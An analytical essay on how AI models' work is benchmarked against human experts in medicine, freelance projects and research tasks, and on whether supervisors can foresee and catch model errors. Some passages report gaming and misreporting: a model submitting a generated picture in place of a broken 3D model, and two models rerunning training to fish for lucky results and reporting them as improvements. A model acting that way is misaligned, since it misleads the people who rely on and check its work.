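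A more important limitation is that the system gave no full recommendation when it was unsure whether a patient needed emergency care. Zeltzer and colleagues left out these visits, about a fifth of those with complete records. A wrong decision may well have done the most harm in these visits. The system also combined older machine-learning methods with medical rules rather than using a language model, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots.

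*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes in Kenya* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. Family physicians rated answers to 507 cases that Kenyan nurses had written, without knowing the source of each answer. On a five-point scale for the severity of possible harm, where 5 is safest, five language models averaged 4.29 to 4.68 and local doctors averaged 3.16. But more than half of the 51 doctors had less than a year's experience, so the result is more relevant to a clinic whose nurses would otherwise ask a junior doctor than to a claim about experts.

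These averages could also hide dangerous answers. If 92% of a model's answers received a 5 and 8% received a 1, it would average 4.68, the same as the safest model in the Kenyan study. Mwaniki and colleagues estimate that the models had a more than 90% chance of scoring at least 4 in most categories, but some of the remaining answers could still be very bad.

### How severity changes the comparison

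A model can produce the best work on average and still make dangerous errors most often. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared senior physicians' hospital records on poisoned patients with versions written by two models. Blinded reviewers scored DeepSeek's records highest for quality, at 24.14 out of 25, compared with 23.86 for the physicians' and 23.30 for GPT-5.1's. But eight of DeepSeek's 256 records contained errors that could cause permanent harm or worse, compared with five of GPT-5.1's and two of the physicians'.

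Zhu and colleagues report that the difference in harmful records is statistically significant (*P* = 0.02), but the counts don't support this. A standard chi-square test on 8, 5 and 2 harmful records out of 256 each gives a *P* value of about 0.16, so differences this large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the true rates were 3.1% and 0.8%, as DeepSeek's and the physicians' records suggest, a study would need roughly 540 records from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study had enough records to compare average quality but too few to compare rare harms.

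The share of errors that are harmful can also mislead, because it doesn't reflect how many errors a model makes. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* reports that 65% of the errors by OpenAI's o3 were harmful, compared with 32% for Mistral Large. But o3 made only 17 errors, 11 of them harmful, while Mistral Large made 114, 37 of them harmful, so a patient would have been safer with o3. Harmful errors may still fall more slowly than errors in general, since o3 made 85% fewer errors than Mistral Large but only 70% fewer harmful ones.

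Counting every error can also make models look worse than they are. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something invented, such as a nonexistent type of brace. About 90% of the 500 answers contained something unsupported, most often a reference the researchers could not verify. Only 13% contained an error that could change a patient's treatment. The models' overall error rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of treatment-changing errors were between 10% and 16%, too close to say which model was safest.

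Allaf and Ozcan decided which errors counted as serious, and another dentist might classify them differently. A language model could do this faster, but its ratings may not match people's. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how students and several models rated faulty descriptions of pictures. The students rated a wrong clothing colour as clearly worse than a wrong age, while most of the models rated the two as about equally serious. The models are now old and the errors were trivial, so this result is only a reason for caution about using models to rate severity.

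Wu and colleagues largely avoid the problem by having physicians rate the severity of each possible error in advance. A program built on language models then only has to match a plan to the rated actions. The program agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.78).

### What a flawless test can rule out

A test without any severe failures does not show that severe failures never happen. If they occur at a rate *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of completing *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

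(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A model could therefore answer all 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly and still have a failure rate of about 1.5%. If each severe failure adds 50 to the loss, as in the earlier example, that rate would raise the loss per case by about 0.75, over seven times the expert's entire loss.

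The rule also gives the test size needed to show that a model is at least as safe as an expert. In the example, the expert's errors cause a loss of 0.10 per case and the model's slips cause a loss of 0.04, so the model's disasters may add at most 0.06.

| Cost of a disaster | Highest acceptable rate | Flawless cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 300 |
| 24 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| 50 | 0.12% | 2,500 |
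| 1,000 | 0.006% | 50,000 |

If one severe failure occurs, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and after two it becomes 6.3. One severe failure in 2,500 cases would raise the upper limit from 0.12% to 0.19%, and the evaluator would need about 1,450 more cases without a severe failure to bring it back to 0.12%.

These figures assume that the cases are independent, which is often untrue. The revised NOHARM benchmark's 1,100 items consist of 100 original cases and ten altered versions of each. Results on versions of the same case have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. For groups of *m* items with a correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent items is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With *m* = 11, the 1,100 items are equivalent to about 116 to 183 independent ones.

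Testing more models may not help much either. Allaf and Ozcan found that treatment-changing errors clustered strongly on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.83 across models. By the same formula, their 500 answers provide about as much information on serious errors as 116 independent answers. Asking one model the same question repeatedly, as evaluators do to calculate pass^k, has the same drawback.

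Choosing the cases carefully can make a test much shorter. If a disaster is possible in only one case in ten, 3,000 randomly chosen cases will include about 300 that matter. An evaluator who can identify those cases beforehand could test just 300 of them. A test with no failures would put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate among the risky cases, or 0.1% overall. However, the model may still fail badly on a case that nobody thought was risky.

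The rule applies to people as well, and no hospital tests a new doctor on 2,500 cases. But hospitals have long experience with doctors who had similar training, and they supervise new ones at first. A newly released model has no comparable record, and evidence about the previous version may not apply to it. This is one reason to introduce medical AI systems in stages, with close supervision at the start.

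## Judging models on professional work

A test question normally contains everything needed to answer it, and graders can check the answer against a key. But someone writing a market report has to find out what the client wants, gather the material and decide when the report is good enough to send. Such a report has no answer key, so evaluators usually ask people who write similar reports to judge it.

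A single flaw can also make a whole piece of work unusable. Suppose a report must meet 20 requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently. Its reports will meet 18 on average, but only 12% will meet all 20. For half of them to meet all 20, the model would need a 96.6% chance of meeting each requirement.

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Its 91 tasks belong to multi-week projects, and the relevant facts are scattered across thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model tested, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced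 unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A reviewer who hasn't read the same files could easily miss those details too.

### Three ways to score a piece of work

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 expert-written tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Experts took seven hours on average to complete a task. Other experts compare the model's work with the human expert's and choose the better one or call it a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which uses 240 real projects that clients had paid freelancers on the platform Upwork to do. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. The freelancers reported spending 29 hours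 per project on average, and the clients paid about $600. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

The Epoch Automation Reports use tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. Graders check each model's work against a rubric, a list of things they would expect from an employee.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch Automation Reports |
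|---|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Graphics, data tools, research reports |
| Standard | An expert's version of the same work | Work a client paid for | What Epoch expects of an employee |
| Score | Share of comparisons won or tied | Share of projects at least as good as the freelancer's | Average share of rubric items met |

A score of 65% therefore means something different on each benchmark. On GDPval, the model's work would be at least as good as the expert's about two times out of three. On RLI, the model would have finished 65% of the projects to a professional standard. On Epoch's tasks, the model might have scored 65% without finishing any of them.

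An invented example shows how far the scores can differ for the same work. A model writes 100 reports that should each meet ten requirements, and a human expert writes a version of each report.

| Model's reports | Number | Preferred to the human's | Client accepts it as it is | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20 | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Clearer than the human's but missing something the client needs | 50 | Yes | No | 9 |
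| Missing several things | 30 | No | No | 7 |

The model wins 70% of the comparisons and meets 86% of the requirements, but the client can use only 20% of the reports without changes. A developer could advertise the model as better than experts even though an employer could not send out its reports unread.

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval, but its automation rate on RLI, the share of projects that passed, was 2.5%. The scoring rules probably explain little of this gap, since both benchmarks require the model's work to be at least as good as a person's. The tasks differ much more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which suit a language model, and the prompt and files supply everything the model needs that it can't look up online. RLI projects take about four times as long and mostly involve images, sound or 3D software. An employer should therefore give more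 weight to the benchmark whose tasks resemble the job, even if the other benchmark's name sounds more demanding.

### What a win rate hides

A win rate counts all losses equally, whether the model's spreadsheet was slightly less tidy than the expert's or the model recommended something illegal. The economics podcast Justified Posteriors reports that catastrophic errors accounted for 2.7% of the AI's losses on GDPval. These included insulting a customer, recommending fraud and suggesting something physically harmful.

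A model that loses half its comparisons would make a catastrophic error on about 1.4% of all tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro, which had the best GDPval score in February 2026, lost only 26%. If the same share of its losses were catastrophic, the rate would be 0.7%. A firm that gave it 1,000 tasks could expect about seven such errors, and the harm from them could easily outweigh the benefit of many slightly better documents.

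Justified Posteriors presumes that people make catastrophic errors much less often than models do. This is plausible, since an account manager who regularly insulted customers would soon lose the job, but it is not a measurement. A fair comparison would also classify the experts' errors on the tasks they lost. A breakdown of losses also leaves out errors that graders may have missed in work they preferred.

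Disagreement between graders also pulls win rates towards 50%. Human graders agreed on which piece of work was better only about 70% of the time. Suppose that one version is always truly better, there are no ties, and each grader independently picks it with probability *q*. Two graders then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.7 when *q* is about 0.82. A model whose work was always slightly worse than the expert's would still win about 18% of comparisons, and one whose work was always slightly better would win only about 82%. This makes a poor model look closer to the experts than it is and hides some of a very good model's lead.

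Results can also depend on how an evaluator treats ties. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons outright and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%. The gap between them is ten points counting only wins, but three counting ties as well. Including ties makes sense for someone deciding whether a model can replace an expert, since equally good work would be enough. But neither figure shows how many losses need only a small correction and how many are serious enough to drive away a customer.

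GDPval also gives models a small advantage over the experts. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of its tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, and a model with web search can now look up what happened.

### From 2.5% to 16% of freelance projects

RLI scores have risen quickly. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, did acceptable work on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that this work was worth $1,720. That is an average of less than $300 per project, about half the usual price, so Manus seems to have succeeded mainly on smaller projects. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4.2%, or ten projects.

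In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* scored Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, or 38 projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. The margin of error is about 4.6 points either way, so chance cannot explain the rise from 2.5%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so 16% probably understates what the best models can do now.

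Part of the increase came from better working conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it was satisfied or the money ran out. But the model itself clearly matters, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 6.3% and 8.3% in the July tests. (Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.)

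The failures also seem to have changed. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions at launch fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with videos cut short or folders left empty. Fable 5's work can look nearly finished. For one project, it redesigned an engagement ring around a different cut of stone, and did so much better than earlier models. But the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept the work.

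GPT-5.5 failed in a more troubling way when it had to plan a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of its 3D model. The 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture and submitted that instead. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted it and discovered the problem when a builder needed the measurements.

Failures like this also make grading hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. Like a benchmark with a faulty answer key, the judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

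A job that takes people longer is not necessarily harder for a model. On RLI, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as jobs took people longer. Models failed at transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly, yet took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The time a job takes people is therefore the wrong criterion for a manager deciding whether to give it to a model or to staff.

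### Epoch's attempts to automate its own work

RLI judges compare a model's work with one freelancer's finished project. Epoch AI instead tested whether models could meet the standards of a particular workplace. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the first test, a small trial in February 2026. Researcher Anson Ho gave AI systems several tasks from the job and counted a task as completed only if the result was good enough to use in practice. The systems failed every task. In one, ChatGPT Atlas moved part of an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site but handled the footnotes badly.

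The October study, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, was larger. Its 11 tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each of six models had its own workspace and Google account and received roughly the information a new employee would have. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

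Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the rubric items on average. All of the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met the easier items, so Hong and colleagues caution against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

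In November, Epoch published another round in which staff graded the models' work against what they expect of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met this standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

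Two Claude models reached the standard for contractors on one task, analysing a data centre, but fell short of the standard for employees. The relevant standard depends on whose work the model would replace. A company that already pays contractors for such analyses, and checks them, might reasonably give the work to the model and keep the checks. It would have less reason to let the model publish the analysis on its own.

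No model passed any task, but before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a task that involved making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates this step in its own work. As with Humanity's Last Exam, leaving out what models can already do makes them look worse, so anyone estimating how much of Epoch's work a model can do should include the chart task.

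The employee standard describes the work Epoch wants. It is not a human baseline in the usual sense, because the published scores do not include a new employee's single attempt without help. People's first drafts often need revision too. If a new employee would have met 85% of the rubric on the first try, Fable 5.2's 82% would be 3 points below the human score, a much smaller gap than the 18 points separating it from the full rubric. The tasks also come from one organisation with its own style, and the October study had only 11 of them, so one complete success or failure could move a simple average by nine points.

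### Which errors would a competent junior make?

Some of the models' errors are also common among junior staff, so a supervisor would recognise them and know how to respond. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics and asked for a new one, the model produced a chart crammed with information, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Beginners often include everything because they don't yet know what the reader needs. Hong found similar weaknesses in research tasks, where models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

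GPT-6 Astra's most instructive error was treating a flaw in its own pilot experiment as a key finding about the capabilities of the AI models it was testing. It had made the ordinary mistake of setting too low a token budget, the limit on how much text a model can produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer.

If a tested model could answer 80% of the questions correctly and the limit cut off 22% of its runs at random, its measured score would fall to about 62%. The real distortion could be larger, since hard questions tend to need more text, and it would be greatest for models that reason at length. A competent junior could easily set the limit too low. But missing answers in more than a fifth of the runs strongly suggest a technical fault, and most juniors would look at a few of those runs or ask a colleague before reporting them as a discovery. Epoch's rules did not allow GPT-6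 Astra to ask anyone, but it could have looked at the runs.

Other errors have less to do with inexperience. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could invent a better way to train a language model, given 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying earlier methods, and Fable 5 achieved none.

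Both models nonetheless reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look good by chance. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average even though nothing has improved. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its own.

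A junior human researcher might well rerun an experiment until it worked too, perhaps without realising it. But a junior who knew that the improvement was chance and still reported it would have committed misconduct, and a supervisor would stop trusting that person's other results. Owen and Bye are unsure whether the models were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. In any of these cases, someone has to check every result before the user can rely on it. GPT-5.5's substitute picture of the bathroom causes the same problem.

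These models also seem to be poor judges of their own work. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, and the Center for AI Safety describes its agents as too optimistic about their output. People overrate their work as well, but a junior usually has a supervisor who sends back the first few attempts. The second agent in the RLI tests played a similar role by criticising the work, which improved the results, but most projects still fell short of what a client would accept.

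## Whether supervisors can foresee and catch the errors

A model can supervise another model by criticising its drafts, but more often a person decides which tasks to give a model and perhaps looks over the results. People who supervise human specialists rely on more than test scores. If a surgeon performs a difficult operation well, the hospital assumes she can also stitch a cut.

This inference is sound when success on both hard and easy cases depends on a single ability. Suppose half of the applicants for a job are strong and half are weak. Strong applicants get 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones right, and weak applicants get 90% and 20%. An applicant who gets one hard case right has an 80% chance of being strong, so the employer can expect a success rate of about 97% on easy cases. An applicant who gets one easy case wrong has only a 9% chance of being strong, and the expected success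 rate on hard cases falls from 50% to 25%. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this way of judging others the Ability Model. If an AI model's results on hard and easy cases are unrelated, the employer can't use one to predict the other.

Workplace safeguards also depend on knowing how people fail. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before surgery so that nobody operates on the wrong one, and count the instruments afterwards. People tend to make errors at the edges of their knowledge, in clusters, and more often when they are tired. They also often say so when a task is beyond their knowledge.

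Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make errors at seemingly random points and with full confidence. A company that wants advice from a model has to be sure both that the model understands what makes a product profitable and that it "won't forget what money is". They think this weirdness calls for new safeguards more than the frequency or severity of the errors does. One of their suggestions is to ask a model the same question repeatedly in different words, which a human expert would not put up with.

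Their description of the errors now looks too strong. The top models' errors on Humanity's First Exam were concentrated in a few families of questions, although not the ones a supervisor of people would have thought to check. Models also give some warning of their errors. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. All the models were overconfident, but most models' estimates distinguished the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance. Still, models are often confident when they are wrong. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), ChatGPT made high-confidence errors on four of 60 legal cases and Meta AI on 19.

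Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, make the stronger demand that failures be "detectable and interpretable" as well as rare. They asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web app for practising three chess endgames in which White can win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but often set up impossible positions, such as one where it was White's turn and Black was already in check. A novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would at least check that the endgames worked. Mineault and colleagues expect later models to fix this particular fault, but they worry that a supervisor who sees the sophisticated parts of the app will not think to check the chess.

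They also find that a good start predicts success less reliably for a model than for a person. On coding tasks, the risk of a fatal mistake falls as the work goes on, but it falls faster for people. If a worker has a 50% chance of completing a task and the risk is constant, getting through the first half raises that chance to 71%. With a standard survival curve (the Weibull) fitted to their figures, the chance rises to about 77% for a model and 86% for a person. Mineault and colleagues attribute the difference to people's ability to monitor and correct their own work. It could also arise because people differ in skill and those who start well tend to be the more skilled, as in the example of the job applicants.

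### Predicting where a model will fail

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) ran the best-known test of whether people can predict a model's errors, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them whether it had answered another question correctly, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

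For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom, for instance, would not affect their estimate for an arithmetic question. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs where people would change their estimate. It predicted that they would do so 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

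Vafa and colleagues then used BERT as a stand-in for people and compared its predicted expectations with the results of eight models. Let *y* be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the probability of success that a person expects. The score for that question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. Someone with this weight would use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 99. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible score, so perfect foresight would earn 1.

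| Confidence a user requires | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and the worst when wrong answers counted far more. Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how a more capable model can do worse. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users give the first model only arithmetic and trust the second with all mathematics. If each of the three subjects has 100 questions, the first model gets 100 right and none wrong, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The more capable model therefore scores lower if a wrong answer counts more than a right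 one.

The example is convincing, but the measured effect is tiny. At the 99% level, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, and because the score is divided by its maximum, the number of those questions doesn't affect it. GPT-4's 0.379 therefore means that people would have expected it to succeed on about 62% of the questions it failed, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. This difference is based on only 500 sampled pairs of questions. GPT-4 presumably failed fewer questions, but the score doesn't reflect that. The study shows that people were bad at telling which questions GPT-4 would fail, but not that using GPT-4 would have led to greater total losses.

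The main judgments all concerned language models, so Vafa and colleagues ran a small extra test to compare models with people. It used 585 pairs of questions in school chemistry and simple logic, and respondents were not told whether a person or a model had answered. When respondents were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person was answering. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) quotes Rambachan's explanation that models do not "show patterns of expertise like people would". The result fits the argument about credentials, but only 15 people supplied the human answers.

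Dreyfuss and Raux tested the inference more directly, using 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, against 67% for people, but its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. For every 10-point rise in the human failure rate, participants lowered their estimate of a person's chance of success by 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by 3.2 points. They seem to have realised that ChatGPT was different, but they should not have lowered their estimate for it at all.

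In a second experiment, participants could learn from feedback whether to give problems to people or to the AI. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which would solve 72% on average. After 60 choices, 55% of participants had found this policy, but 34% gave the AI everything, which would solve only 66%. When Dreyfuss and Raux removed the AI's name and chatty manner and presented it as a black box, 73% found the best policy.

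Those models are long out of date, and people have had more practice since. Later studies find the same tendency in weaker or narrower forms. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' predictions of GPT-4o's choices in decision problems were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. A model's explanations may not make its answers much easier to predict. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

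Specialists may be better at foreseeing model errors. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments more accurately when human experts had rated those outcomes as easier and more feasible to predict. The models' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. An expert's sense of difficulty is therefore useful for sorting a large batch of tasks, as the earlier studies of mazes and sudoku also suggest, but much less useful for deciding that a particular easy task needs no check.

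### Catching errors in the output

A supervisor who can't predict an error may still notice it in the finished work. Most experiments on this come from medicine and measure automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when there is good reason not to.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of the estimates were wrong. In an earlier study, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read real mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

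| Reviewers | Accuracy with correct AI advice | Accuracy with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written reports: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written reports: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped in both studies. It protected the advanced residents almost completely, but very experienced radiologists were still wrong on more than half of the misleading cases. The difference may have to do with trust. Half of the estimates shown to the advanced residents were wrong, so they probably soon stopped relying on them, and their median confidence in the wrong ones was the lowest possible. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Reviewing a good model's work is more like the radiologists'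 situation, since a reviewer may see hundreds of correct outputs before the first serious error.

The table doesn't show how reviewers would have done without advice, so part of each drop could come from losing helpful advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes that comparison. When the AI was inaccurate, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% with the AI. Withholding the AI's doubtful advice raised the 50% to 55%, but it also made clinicians miss more patients who needed treatment.

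Training in the use of AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors put the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for doctors given error-free advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, accuracy on the cases with flawed advice was only about 62%. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

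Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer may limit the damage. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could change their answer. They changed it to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments, and more than half of these changes (38) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Such mistakes occurred in only about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them more common, but when they happened, it made the experts' estimates less accurate.

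Warning supervisors to check an AI's work helps less than one might hope. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experienced teachers rate videos, then showed them an AI judge's scores and told them to verify the scores rather than copy them. The researchers had secretly changed 26 of these scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Given one changed score and one sound score picked at random, there is a 77% chance that the teachers agreed less with the changed one. This is clearly better than the 50% from guessing, but the errors were large and the teachers could check them against the video.

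Reviewers are much better at catching errors when they already know what the output should say. The review *For the record* reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can recognise a wrong drug name without looking anything up. Omissions were harder to spot because they leave nothing wrong on the page. This is worrying for medical advice, where omissions made up most of the severe errors in the first NOHARM study.

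Scientists can overlook a model's errors even when the questions are about their own papers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, watched ten scientists check a model's answers to questions about papers they had written. The scientists readily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers, but a checklist of 20 kinds of error appeared to help them find others they had missed, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from checking the answers a second time.

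Checking against the source matters more than reading carefully. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model check financial summaries with planted errors. The model caught none of the errors when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but no reviewer can tell from a plausible revenue figure alone that it is wrong.

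### Does the strangeness matter?

Human experts also fail in odd ways. Rotating staff would not have stopped the radiologists from giving up a correct reading because of a suggestion on a screen. In the problems about everyday events, Studdiford and Lupyan found that replacing coffee with stew changed most people's answers. Schneier and Sanders concede that people are sensitive to wording too, but they argue that incomprehensible mistakes are rare in people and that we tend not to put those who make them in charge of decisions. The better reply is that a manager can tolerate unusual errors if she knows how often they occur and has a check that catches them.

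Users can also learn a tool's faults. Of 380 law students surveyed for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 42% had encountered invented court cases more than occasionally. This group reported checking AI output often, at 4.2 on a five-point scale. But invented cases are an easy fault to learn because they are notorious and a search reveals them. General experience with AI did not protect the clinicians in the selective-prediction study, where experienced users fell from 61% to 52% on the cases the AI got wrong. A new version of the model can also make what users have learned obsolete.

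Users who treat every strange error as proof of incompetence may also reject a tool that would have helped them. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes by a parenting chatbot that usually gave useful answers. Asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one or, more strangely, recommend baby food. Both answers are useless, but parents who saw the stranger kind of error lost more trust, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable kind.

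The most important objection is that a model that does less harm in total is better, however strange its errors are, which is right if the total is measured after the work has been checked. Suppose an expert is wrong in 10% of cases and a colleague catches 80% of the errors, leaving 2% of cases wrong. A model is wrong in only 5% of cases, but the colleague catches 40% of its errors, leaving 3% wrong. If all errors are equally harmful, replacing the expert makes the service worse, even though the model makes half as many errors. The colleague would have to catch more than 60% of the model's errors for the service to improve. Comparisons of unchecked answers, which include most of the medical studies of severity, can't show whether a model would do less harm after checking.

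### Delegation, review and spot checks

The strangeness of a model's errors matters least when nobody checks the output. Errors then go uncaught whether the expert or the model makes them, so the better choice is the one with the lower expected loss. However, the manager still has to decide which tasks to delegate, and can't safely assume that a model that succeeds on hard tasks will succeed on easy ones. The participants who gave the AI everything in the 60-round experiment made this kind of mistake. The manager can guard against it by measuring the model on a sample of the actual tasks, including those that seem too easy to test.

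Schneier and Sanders's argument is strongest when a person reviews every case, because the result then depends on whether the reviewer looks in the right place. Visibly absurd errors are much easier to catch than impossible chess positions or misquoted judgments. A reviewer who doesn't know where the model fails can still look up every citation and compare every figure with its source, but this takes time. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that oversight requires a clinician with the knowledge, mental space and authority to intervene, not just one who is present.

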